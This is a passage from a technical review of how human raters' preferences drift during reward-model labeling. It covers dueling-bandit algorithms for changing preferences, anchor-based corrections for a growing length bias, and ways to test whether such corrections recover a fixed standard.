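| Discount of 0.99 per rating | 0.581 |
| Window of 1,000 ratings | 0.560 |
| Random choice | 0.542 |

Without drift, PEARL scored 0.681, about the same as always choosing the highest prediction (0.684). Selective forgetting therefore barely lowered the score when preferences were stable, and it helped when many of them reversed at once.

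The comparison with uniform forgetting is less convincing. PRISM has about 1,500 users, so a window of 1,000 ratings holds less than one rating per user on average. A discount of 0.99 halves the weight of evidence after 69 ratings, most of which come from other users. Forgetting is very fast at these settings, and a longer window or a separate discount for each user might have done better. The discount also applied to the system's uncertainty rather than to the training loss, so the result isn't evidence against methods such as NS-DPO.

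The simulated change also reversed every rating from each affected user, so their views on accuracy, length and everything else changed together. This test therefore can't show whether PEARL forgets one preference while keeping another. It mainly shows that the system can concentrate on the users who changed. In a more gradual test, where 75% of users changed over the first three passes, PEARL's advantage over the version without step 2 was only 0.002. At the end of the first pass in the main test, PEARL had no clear lead over always choosing the highest prediction. The first pass is closer to real use than the later ones because people don't repeat the same interactions ten times.

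PEARL changes which responses the system tries, and its reward model still trains on only the latest 2,000 ratings. A team with a fixed set of comparisons would need to apply the idea to the training loss. If anchor items show that raters have changed only how they judge length, the team could discount old pairs that differ greatly in length and keep the rest at full weight. If 2,000 of 10,000 comparisons differed that much, the other 8,000 would be unaffected. Letting only the weight raters give to length vary over time, as in the dynamic models, would preserve even more information, because the old pairs could still inform the model about other qualities.

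Both versions still require choosing a target. PEARL reacts to any surprising rating, and ratings from a user who is tired or clicking carelessly can be just as surprising as ratings from one whose preferences have changed.

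## Choosing which outputs to compare while preferences change

The corrections so far work on comparisons already collected, but a team can also decide, as labels come in, which outputs raters should compare next. Most of the theory on this concerns the dueling bandit, in which an algorithm repeatedly picks two options, observes which one the rater prefers, and incurs a penalty for picking poor ones. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) describes language-model training in these terms, with the prompt as context and two responses as the options. The main results on changing preferences cover a simpler case, in which the same K options, such as five versions of a chatbot, are compared over T rounds.

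### Static and dynamic regret

The penalty depends on which option counts as best. This is usually the Condorcet winner, the option that raters prefer to each of the others more than half the time. An option's margin is the winner's chance of beating it minus 0.5, and the penalty in each round is the average margin of the two picks. If the winner would beat one pick 70% of the time and the other 60%, the penalty is (0.2 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.15. Regret is the sum of the penalties. The penalty is zero only if the algorithm picks the winner for both places, but comparing the winner with itself provides no information.

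Static regret compares the algorithm with the best single option for the whole campaign, while dynamic regret compares it with the best option in each round. *ANACONDA* (Kleine Buening and Saha, 2022) illustrates the difference with an example in which raters always prefer A to B for 500 rounds, then always prefer B to A for the next 500. An algorithm that picks A for both places in every round has zero static regret, because always picking B would have done no better. But it incurs a dynamic regret of 0.5 in each of the last 500 rounds, for a total of 250, the same as random picks would score.

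If the ranking could flip unpredictably in every round, no algorithm could do better than guessing. Guarantees on dynamic regret therefore depend on how much preferences change. The bounds below leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so they give regret's growth rate but not its size. If a bound grows more slowly than T, the average penalty per round shrinks toward zero as the campaign gets longer.

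### Detecting changes and restarting

Kolpaczki, Bengs and Hüllermeier (2022), in *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, assume that a campaign consists of M periods, with constant preferences within each period and a sudden change between one and the next. Their Monitored Dueling Bandits method adds a change detector to any ordinary dueling-bandit algorithm:

1. Reserve a share γ of the rounds for tests that go through all pairs of options in turn. The ordinary algorithm picks the pairs in the other rounds.
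2. Keep the last w test results for each pair.
3. Once a pair has w results, count one option's wins in the older half and in the newer half.
4. If the counts differ by more than a threshold, discard all results and restart the ordinary algorithm.

Suppose support for A over B falls from 70% to 50%, and the window holds 100 comparisons from before the change and 100 from after. A should win about 70 of the first hundred and 50 of the second, a difference of about three standard errors. The threshold needs to be high because the method checks every pair repeatedly, and each check could raise a false alarm.

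The regret is at most of order K√(MT)/δ, plus the regret of the ordinary algorithm if it were restarted at the exact time of every change. At each change, one pair's win probability moves the most, and δ is the smallest of these movements. The team must know M, T and δ in advance. With five options, ten periods of 100,000 rounds and changes of 60 percentage points, the recommended settings give windows of about 420 comparisons and use about 9% of rounds for tests. For changes of 20 points, each window would need about 3,800 comparisons, and the tests couldn't fill all ten windows before the next change.

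Testing adds less regret under a more lenient measure called weak regret, which counts only the better of the two picks. A round adds no regret as long as the winner is one of them, so the other place can be used for testing. Kolpaczki and colleagues' DETECT method uses this by finding a likely winner and then comparing it with each other option in turn until a win rate shifts.

Another of their methods, Beat the Winner Reset, has no separate detector. A leader faces one challenger at a time, and the first to reach a set number of wins becomes or remains the leader. The target rises each time the leader survives and returns to its starting value when the leader loses. If the winner beats every other option at least 60% of the time, the target is 67 wins in the first contest and about 170 by the tenth in a row. The weak regret is at most of order KM log(K + T)/Δ², where Δ is the winner's smallest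 margin over any option in any period, here 0.1. The method can be run without knowing M or T, but a team has to guess Δ to set the targets.

### Adversarial weighting

Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, adjust the chance of picking each option without trying to detect changes. Their algorithm, DEX3.S, keeps two sets of weights, one for each place in the comparison. In each round it does the following:

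1. Pick an option for each place, usually in proportion to the weights but occasionally at random.
2. Give the preferred option a reward of 1 and the other a reward of 0, and divide each reward by the chance of having picked that option. A win for an option with a 10% chance counts as about 10, which makes up for how rarely the algorithm tries it.
3. Increase each option's weight exponentially with its estimated reward.
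4. Add a small fraction of the total weight to every option.

The last step lets the algorithm recover after preferences change. Without it, an option that lost for months could have so little weight that the algorithm would take a very long time to favor it again.

Regret is at most of order √(MKT) if the team knows M, and M√(KT) if it doesn't. With 10 options (K), 100,000 rounds (T) and 16 periods (M), these expressions equal 4,000 and 16,000, so the bound is four times larger when M is unknown.

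Saha and Gupta measure gradual change by the total variation V. It is similar to the drift budget for NS-DPO, but it takes the largest change in any pair's win probability between consecutive rounds and sums these changes over all rounds. If V is known, the regret is at most of order V^(1/3) K^(1/3) T^(2/3).

Saha and Gupta show that both bounds that assume a known amount of change are essentially the best possible, by constructing cases in which every algorithm has regret of at least that order. The practical advantage is less clear, because in their simulations DEX3.S did only slightly better than REX3, an older algorithm with no guarantee on dynamic regret.

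### Adapting to an unknown amount of change

Hardly any team knows in advance how often its raters will change. Kleine Buening and Saha's algorithm, ANACONDA, handles this by retrying options that it has already ruled out:

1. Start an episode with every option on a list of good options.
2. In each round, compare two options picked at random from those still active.
3. Remove an option if, over any stretch of rounds, another option's estimated lead over it is too large to be noise.
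4. At random times, start a replay that makes all the options active again for a while.
5. When no good options remain, begin a new episode.

The algorithm needs replays because an option that loses in March could be the winner by June, and the algorithm could not detect this if it had stopped trying that option. Short replays are more common than long ones. When an episode has lasted 10,000 rounds, a 4-round replay has a 1 in 200 chance of starting in any given round, and a 400-round replay has a 1 in 2,000 chance. With high probability, a new episode begins only if the winner has changed.

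ANACONDA's regret is at most of order K√(WT), where W is the number of periods during which the winner stays the same. W can be much smaller than M. For example, if A always beats B and C 55% of the time, while B and C swap places every round, M equals T but W is 1. The lower bound is of order √(KWT), so ANACONDA's guarantee has the best possible dependence on W and T but may be larger than necessary by a factor of √K.

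Even W can exaggerate the difficulty, since the winner may change briefly or by a tiny margin. Suk and Agarwal (2023), in *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?*, therefore count only significant shifts. An option has significant regret if its margins over some stretch of n rounds add up to at least √(Kn). With four options, one that loses to the winner 55–45, a margin of 0.05, reaches this level after 1,600 rounds, when both the sum and the threshold are 80. A significant shift occurs when every option has had significant regret since the last shift.

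The METASWIFT algorithm also uses replays and restarts, but it keeps one candidate in every comparison and picks only the opponent at random. It replaces the candidate when another option has built up a clear lead over the sequence of past candidates. This avoids estimating all K² pairs. The regret is at most of order √(KLT), where L is the number of significant shifts plus one, which matches the lower bound.

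| Algorithm | Amount of change known in advance? | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored Dueling Bandits | Yes, M and δ | K√(MT)/δ, plus the ordinary algorithm's regret | √(KMT) |
| DEX3.S, sudden changes | Yes, M | √(KMT) | √(KMT) |
| DEX3.S, gradual change | Yes, V | V^(1/3) K^(1/3) T^(2/3) | V^(1/3) K^(1/3) T^(2/3) |
| ANACONDA | No | K√(WT) | √(KWT) |
| METASWIFT | No | √(KLT), under two conditions on preferences | √(KLT) |

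Suk and Agarwal also simulated 50,000 rounds with ten options, shuffling the ranking at each change. The table shows the average dynamic regret.

| Algorithm | No changes | Four changes |
|---|---|---|
| METASWIFT | 3,048 | 3,346 |
| ANACONDA | 4,863 | 5,331 |
| Interleaved Filtering, which assumes fixed preferences | 140 | 14,142 |
| Random pairs | 18,688 | 18,684 |

METASWIFT had less than a quarter of Interleaved Filtering's regret when preferences changed, but about 22 times as much when they didn't. It therefore makes sense to check for drift with hidden repeats before using an algorithm designed for changing preferences.

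### When adaptation is impossible

METASWIFT's guarantee requires preferences to meet two conditions in every round. When A beats B and B beats C, strong stochastic transitivity requires A's margin over C to be at least as large as either of the other two margins. The stochastic triangle inequality requires that margin to be no larger than the sum of the other two.

Suk and Agarwal prove that without both conditions, no algorithm can adapt to significant shifts alone. Their proof uses three options, such as a formal, a plain and a joking answer. In half the rounds, chosen at random, raters always prefer formal to joking, but they prefer formal to plain and plain to joking only just over half the time. In the other rounds, raters have the opposite preferences. This violates the triangle inequality, because the margin between formal and joking is 0.5 and the other two margins are almost zero.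 A Bradley–Terry model couldn't produce these preferences, because if formal beat plain 51% of the time and plain beat joking 51% of the time, formal would beat joking only 52% of the time.

The plain answer is always almost as good as the winner, so there are no significant shifts and an ideal algorithm would keep picking it. But averaged over both kinds of rounds, every pair splits 50–50, so an algorithm can't tell from the comparisons which answer is safe. If it always picked the plain answer, it would do badly in a mirror-image case where the formal answer was safe. Every algorithm has a regret of at least T/8 in some case of this kind, so its average regret per round doesn't shrink toward zero as T grows. A similar example that violates only the transitivity condition gives the same result.

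This doesn't rule out adaptation in general. ANACONDA's bound based on winner changes holds without either condition, but it is useless here because the winner changes about every other round.

Bradley–Terry preferences meet both conditions, which is encouraging for reward models. But the combined preferences of a mixed group of raters may not, even if each rater is consistent. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A, so there is no Condorcet winner.

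*Adversarial Multi-dueling Bandits* (2024) uses the Borda winner, the option with the highest average chance of beating a randomly chosen option, which always exists. In *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion* (Suk and Agarwal, 2024), regret against a changing Borda winner is at most of order K^(1/3) B^(1/3) T^(2/3), where K is the number of options, T is the number of rounds, and B counts periods between significant changes in the winner. This bound matches the lower bound, and the algorithm needs no conditions on preferences or advance knowledge of B. However, T^(2/3) grows faster than √T. With a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000. The Borda winner can also change when a team adds or removes an option, even if no rater has changed.

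### Extensions to contexts and language models

Real campaigns use new prompts all the time, so a practical method has to generalize from features of the prompt and response. Recent papers each cover part of this problem. *LLM Routing with Dueling Feedback* (2025) uses comparisons to choose a language model for each query, but its reward function never changes. *Nonstationary Generalized Linear Bandits with Discounted Online Mirror Descent* (2026) allows the weights on features to drift and discounts old data, but its algorithm receives a reward for one option instead of a comparison between two. *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo, 2025) handles comparisons and changing preferences in tasks where each choice affects what comes next, but it requires a finite list of situations.

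*Online Convex Optimization with Dueling Feedback* (Lu, Jadav and colleagues, 2026) replaces the list of options with a continuous setting, such as the weights used to combine several rewards. The method picks a random direction, compares one setting on each side of the current one along that direction, and moves toward the winner. Its regret over T rounds is at most of order T^(3/4) √(1 + P/D), where P is the total distance the best setting moves during the campaign and D is the width of the allowed range. A team doesn't need to know P to use the method. If P stays fixed, halving the bound on average regret takes 16 times as many comparisons. The theory assumes that each round's loss is convex, which rules out separate good settings with worse ones between them.

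Personalized assistants face a related problem. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that if a user's preferences switch even once at an unknown time, an assistant that never uses feedback after acting can make a number of mistakes proportional to the time horizon T. If the assistant updates after its first mistake following each switch, its mistakes are proportional to the number of switches. The second result assumes that a single correction reveals the right action, but one noisy comparison reveals much less.

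### Applying the theory to reward-model data

A labeling campaign benefits from re-testing comparisons that seem settled. If a team stops comparing two response styles once one is clearly ahead, it can't find out whether raters later change their minds. The right amount of re-testing depends on how much preferences change. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy prove that, when raters score single responses, no fixed rate of exploration keeps regret low both when preferences are stable and when they shift. A team could start with a low rate and raise it after surprising results.

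Restarting also carries over, but only for a team that wants to model current preferences. That team can start its training window at the date of the detected change. A team with a fixed standard should instead keep the old labels and investigate the new ones.

The bounds don't transfer well to this setting because they assume a short list of options. If 10,000 comparisons involve 10,000 different responses, √(KT) is 10,000, which is as large as the number of comparisons, so the guarantee is not useful. A team could treat model versions or broad response styles as the options, but this would ignore differences within each group.

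The algorithms also treat all judgments as one stream. If the raters on the evening shift prefer shorter answers and start doing more of the work, the win rates will change even though no rater's preferences have. Keeping the mix of raters constant in the test comparisons, or using separate windows for each rater, would prevent this false alarm, though separate windows need far more data.

Low regret is also a questionable goal for training a reward model. A paid rater loses little by reading a poor answer, and the reward model needs examples of poor answers to score them correctly, but an algorithm that minimizes regret increasingly compares the best option with itself. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, find that even existing online methods that explore deliberately tend to collect comparisons that miss the most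 informative uncertainties about reward differences. *PREFER* (2026), which personalizes review summaries, has a regret bound for changing preferences but warns that the bound doesn't establish how closely its estimates track those preferences.

Like discounting, dynamic regret treats the latest judgments as correct, even when they come from tired raters. Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, instead assume that the true preference stays fixed and an adversary flips C of the labels. Their algorithm gives less weight to uncertain comparisons, and its regret is at most of order d√T/κ + dC/κ, where d is the number of features and κ is the smallest slope of the function that converts score gaps into choice probabilities. This suits a team with a fixed standard if only a few labels are bad. If raters flip 10% of their labels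 throughout the campaign, C is T/10, and the bound no longer guarantees that the average regret shrinks toward zero.

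## Checking which method recovers a stable signal

Pooling, a sliding window, discounting and anchor items can produce four different reward models from the same labels. An artificial example with known drift shows how much the choice of target affects which method appears best.

### Ten batches with a rising weight on length

Suppose a campaign has ten batches of equal size. In the first, raters follow the original rubric and give length no extra weight. The extra weight then rises by 0.1 log-odds per hundred words with each batch, reaching 0.9 in the tenth. By then, raters choose a response over an equally good one that is 100 words shorter 71% of the time. Nothing else about the raters or the outputs changes.

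If a model has a single length weight, its fitted value is roughly the average of the ten batches' true values, weighted by each batch's weight in the training loss. Pooling gives 0.45, and a window covering the last three batches gives (0.7 + 0.8 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.80. Discounting with γ = 0.8 per batch gives 0.62, because the weighted average age of the comparisons is 2.8 batches.

| Method | Fitted length weight | Error against fixed standard (0) | Error against current preference (0.9) | Effective size in batches |
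|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 10 |
| Discounting, γ = 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 7.3 |
| Last three batches | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 3 |
| Separate weight per batch, with anchors | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | Anchors only, for length |

Of the first three methods, pooling recovers the fixed standard best and the window recovers it worst. The order reverses when the target is raters' current preference. Carroll and colleagues ask which version of a person's changing preferences a method implicitly optimizes when it treats them as static. Here, pooling optimizes raters' average preference over the campaign, which they held only briefly, around the middle.

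The methods can also rank two responses differently. Suppose response A is better than response B by 0.7 under the original rubric, and B is 100 words longer. The pooled model scores A higher by 0.25 and the discounted model scores A higher by 0.08, but the window model scores B higher by 0.10, and raters in the tenth batch would also prefer B.

Effective size matters much less than the target in this example. With 400 comparisons per batch between closely matched responses that differ by 100 words, the first three estimates have standard errors between 0.03 and 0.06. For a team that wants to estimate current preference, the window has a lower total error than discounting unless batches contain fewer than about a dozen comparisons.

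### Adding anchors from the original rubric

The last method in the table gives each batch its own extra length weight, w_t, and drops it when scoring responses, leaving only the reward model's length weight, u. As with other batch coefficients, comparisons determine only the sum u + w_t, which is 0 in the first batch and 0.9 in the tenth.

Anchor pairs determine the value of u. The team asks reference raters to label these pairs strictly under the original rubric, and includes the labels in the loss without any w_t. If the reference raters give length no extra weight, u is 0 and the batch weights account for all the drift. If the team later wants the current preference instead, it can add the tenth batch's weight back.

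Training on the first batch alone would also avoid length error, but it would discard 90% of the data about other qualities. Once every batch has a free length weight, the ordinary labels provide no information about u, so its estimate depends on the anchor pairs. With 400 anchor pairs whose responses differ by 100 words, the standard error of u is about 0.1, but with 20 pairs it is about 0.45, as large as the error from pooling. The anchors should include current outputs, because otherwise the model has to extend the original standard to responses that no reference rater has judged.

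Any bias in the anchor labels goes into the reward. If the reference raters have an extra length weight of 0.3, u becomes 0.3 and the batch weights run from −0.3 to 0.6. The sum of u and each batch weight is unchanged, so the model fits all ten batches exactly as well as before, and the fit doesn't reveal the bias. If raters from the tenth batch label the anchors, u becomes 0.9, which is twice the error from pooling. A team can partly guard against this by keeping verdicts from the first batch and checking whether the reference raters still agree with them.

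If a feature has no batch weights, drift in how much raters favor it stays in the reward. For example, if raters' weight on a confident tone rises steadily from 0 to 0.5, an error of about 0.25 remains, much as it would with pooling.

### Why held-out labels favor the biased model

Most teams test a reward model on labels held out from the same campaign. In the example above, raters in the tenth batch choose B over A 55% of the time. The window model also picks B, so it agrees with 55% of their labels. A model that has recovered the original standard picks A and agrees with only 45%. Testing on the tenth batch therefore favors the window model, and testing on a random sample from all ten batches similarly favors the pooled model.

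Outside preference modeling, researchers can sometimes compare biased labels with real outcomes. In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) used a dataset of 856 records containing both people's predictions of students' school results and the actual results. They trained models on the human predictions, using methods designed to reduce differences in how the models treat groups of students. Fairer models were less accurate on held-out human predictions but more accurate on the actual results. Methods with a better trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the human predictions did worse on the actual results.

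The dataset is small, and the actual results probably contain some bias too. For preferences, the nearest substitute for such results is a set of verdicts from reference raters, which are still human judgments but don't come from the raters whose drift the team is trying to remove.

### The targets of published tests

Published tests of these methods measure success against different targets, so their gains aren't comparable. Raj tested the offset correction on later ratings by the same person, which shows whether the correction predicts that person's ratings. Son and colleagues counted the newest labels as correct, which shows whether discounting follows current preference. Simulations of exam raters compare estimates with the true values that generated the scores, so they can directly measure how well a method recovers a stable signal, but only for raters who behave as the simulation assumes.

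*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) tested models on real people's later choices. Participants decided which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, making 60 choices in each of three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six pairs appeared twice in every session. The analysis covers the 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, they departed from their usual answer on a repeated pair about 6% to 20% of the time, more often on harder pairs.

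The researchers then trained a model on each person's choices in one session and tested it on later sessions. Among the 153 least stable people, errors increased with distance from the training session in three of four comparisons. Apart from the repeated pairs, the patients' characteristics were random in every session, so a change in the material probably doesn't explain the increase. But the researchers had selected this group partly because models fitted to different sessions disagreed, so some increase in error was to be expected.

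Even this study can't show which session a model should match. Some participants came to rely on fewer of the patients' characteristics, which might reflect fatigue or a more settled view. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone don't reveal why people changed, and recommend collecting their reasons too. A labeling team could ask annotators to briefly explain their choices on a sample of repeated items.

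None of these tests checked whether a correction could recover annotators' earlier standard from labels they gave after drifting, so a team that wants a fixed standard has to run that test itself.

### Injecting a known drift

A team can create drift in real data and check whether each method removes it:

1. Assign real comparisons to ten batches at random, ignoring their original dates. This spreads any existing drift, and any change in the outputs, evenly across the batches.
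2. Set aside a test set and leave its labels unchanged.
3. In the training data, switch a growing share of choices from the shorter response to the longer one. For an evenly split pair, switching 42% of the choices for the shorter response raises support for the longer one from 50% to 71%, which matches the weight of 0.9 for a difference of 100 words.
4. Train a reward model with each method and score it on the unchanged test set. Then score it on a copy with the same alterations as the tenth batch.

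The unchanged labels represent the fixed standard, and the altered copy represents current preference. The original labels may have their own biases, but the team knows exactly what bias it added and can measure how much of it remains. Anchors for this test should come from unaltered comparisons outside the test set, since a method trained on the test labels would have an unfair advantage.

This test is too favorable to the method if the team alters labels by length and then fits a length weight for each batch, because the correction then has the same form as the added bias. A second run should alter labels by a feature that the correction doesn't include, such as tone. A third should leave the labels alone and put pairs with better outputs in later batches, so that any rater drift the method finds is a mistake.

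*PREFER* compared estimated preferences with a simulated user's true preferences as they changed. The user's interest shifted gradually from one aspect of product reviews to another. Both versions of the method lagged behind the shift because feedback arrived only after each interaction. If the estimates had been compared with the user's starting preference throughout, the slower version would have looked better.

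Running step 1 without step 3 shows what a method does when there is no drift. With 400 comparisons per batch, estimated length weights will often differ from zero by 0.1 and occasionally by 0.2 by chance. Repeating the shuffle many times shows the range of these chance results, and a real change should fall outside it. To save computing time, the team can keep the reward model fixed and refit only the batch weights.

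The correction should also leave accuracy on the unchanged test set about the same, apart from the precision that windows and discounting cost.

### Training periods and test periods

Real drift is harder to check because nobody knows its true size. In *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) trained language models on data from one period and tested them on data from another to study how the models become outdated. They kept the training sets for each task about the same size and compared models on the same test period, so that they wouldn't mistake a difficult test set for an outdated model.

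The table applies this design to the earlier pair, in which A is better by 0.7 and B is 100 words longer. Each entry is the average log-likelihood per comparison, and values closer to zero are better.

| Trained on | Tested on batch 1 | Tested on batch 5 | Tested on batch 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch 1 | −0.64 | −0.70 | −0.79 |
| Batch 5 | −0.65 | −0.68 | −0.72 |
| Batch 10 | −0.73 | −0.71 | −0.69 |

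The fair comparison is down a column, where every model is tested on the same batch. On batch 10, the model trained on batch 1 scores 0.10 worse than the model trained on batch 10. Across the top row, the model trained on batch 1 scores 0.15 worse on batch 10 than on batch 1, but part of that difference arises because raters are more evenly split on this pair in batch 10, so even a perfectly matched model scores worse there.

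Luu and colleagues summarize each task by the average drop in performance for each time step between training and testing. On a scale of 0 to 100, models lost 7.7 points a year at identifying American politicians' party from their tweets, but only about 0.3 at predicting ratings from restaurant reviews. They don't try to separate changes in language from changes in how the text relates to the labels.

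A labeling team can partly separate changes in the outputs from changes in the raters by including the same anchor pairs in every column and relabeling them each period. An extra column should contain labels made under the original rubric, including labels for current outputs. A method aimed at that fixed standard should do best in the extra column, while a method aimed at current preference should do best on the latest labels.

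A team can also retrain each method as the campaign grows and watch the estimated length weight. After four, seven and ten batches, the example gives the following values:

| Method | After 4 batches | After 7 batches | After 10 batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Discounting, γ = 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| Last three batches | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Anchored weights | 0 | 0 | 0 |

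The estimates from the first three methods change with the raters, at different speeds. Only the anchored estimate stays steady. A steady estimate can still be wrong, since anchors with a constant bias of 0.3 would produce an estimate of 0.3 every time.

### Testing what the trained model writes

Good results on anchors don't guarantee that the correction will work once a language model trains on the reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) proves that scores on a fixed set of responses can't distinguish a successful bias correction from one that lowers true quality or moves the problem to another feature. This holds even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every response. Training changes which responses the language model produces, and the fixed set may contain few like the new ones.

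They demonstrated this with a small Llama model trained to score well on a reward model. Adding a penalty for length made its answers shorter, as intended, but the model also began expressing more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. A drift correction might do less damage, because it removes only the increase in the weight raters give to length instead of penalizing all length.

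Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published bias corrections and found none that reported enough evidence to rule out these failures. They recommend testing a correction with at least two starting language models, on responses selected using the corrected reward or written by a model trained on it. They also recommend reporting changes in length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness. For rater drift, a team could train one language model with the correction and one without it, then ask reference raters to compare the two models' answers under the original rubric.

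### Signs of over-correction

A correction has gone too far if it removes real improvements along with the drift. Reference raters can check this by comparing old and new outputs in one session. If their choices put the new outputs ahead by 0.5 on average but the corrected reward gives a gap of only 0.1, the correction has probably removed most of a real gain. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest looking for shifts around rubric updates, new model versions and changes in vendor policy. If an estimated rater offset jumps with every model release, it may reflect changes in the model rather than in the raters.

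Removing all credit for length is a common way to make this mistake. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often prefer longer answers because they contain more detail, and that some users explicitly ask for it. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer output was higher quality in 99.3% of the original human comparisons. The researchers regenerated the outputs with the lengths reversed and asked returning annotators to judge the pairs again. They conclude that even this doesn't separate length bias from quality, because rewriting to a word count can change the content.

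Over-correction has already appeared in widely used reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had an incorrect answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a correct answer more than twice as long. A model without length bias should prefer each correct answer to the incorrect one equally often. An older model favored the long answers. Several newer models, trained on data curated to remove a preference for length, penalized long answers and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. A team can run the same test before and after a drift correction.

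Discarding old data can also remove the model's training data on rare topics. Suppose 40 comparisons about tax law all come from the first two batches. The three-batch window drops all of them. With γ = 0.8, their combined weight is about 6, so they influence training as much as six new comparisons. Their effective sample size could still be close to 40, because the formula depends only on how evenly the weights are spread. The team should add up the weights for each topic and test accuracy by topic.

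Average accuracy can improve even as a correction makes predictions worse for raters with unusual views. For example, if accuracy falls from 70% to 55% for a tenth of the raters but rises from 70% to 74% for the rest, the average still rises to about 72%. The team can detect this by comparing accuracy for each rater before and after the correction, if it has enough held-out labels per person. Repeated items can then help explain the change. If a rater disagrees with the majority but gives the same verdicts in March and June, the disagreement is probably a stable view, which a correction for drift should not remove.
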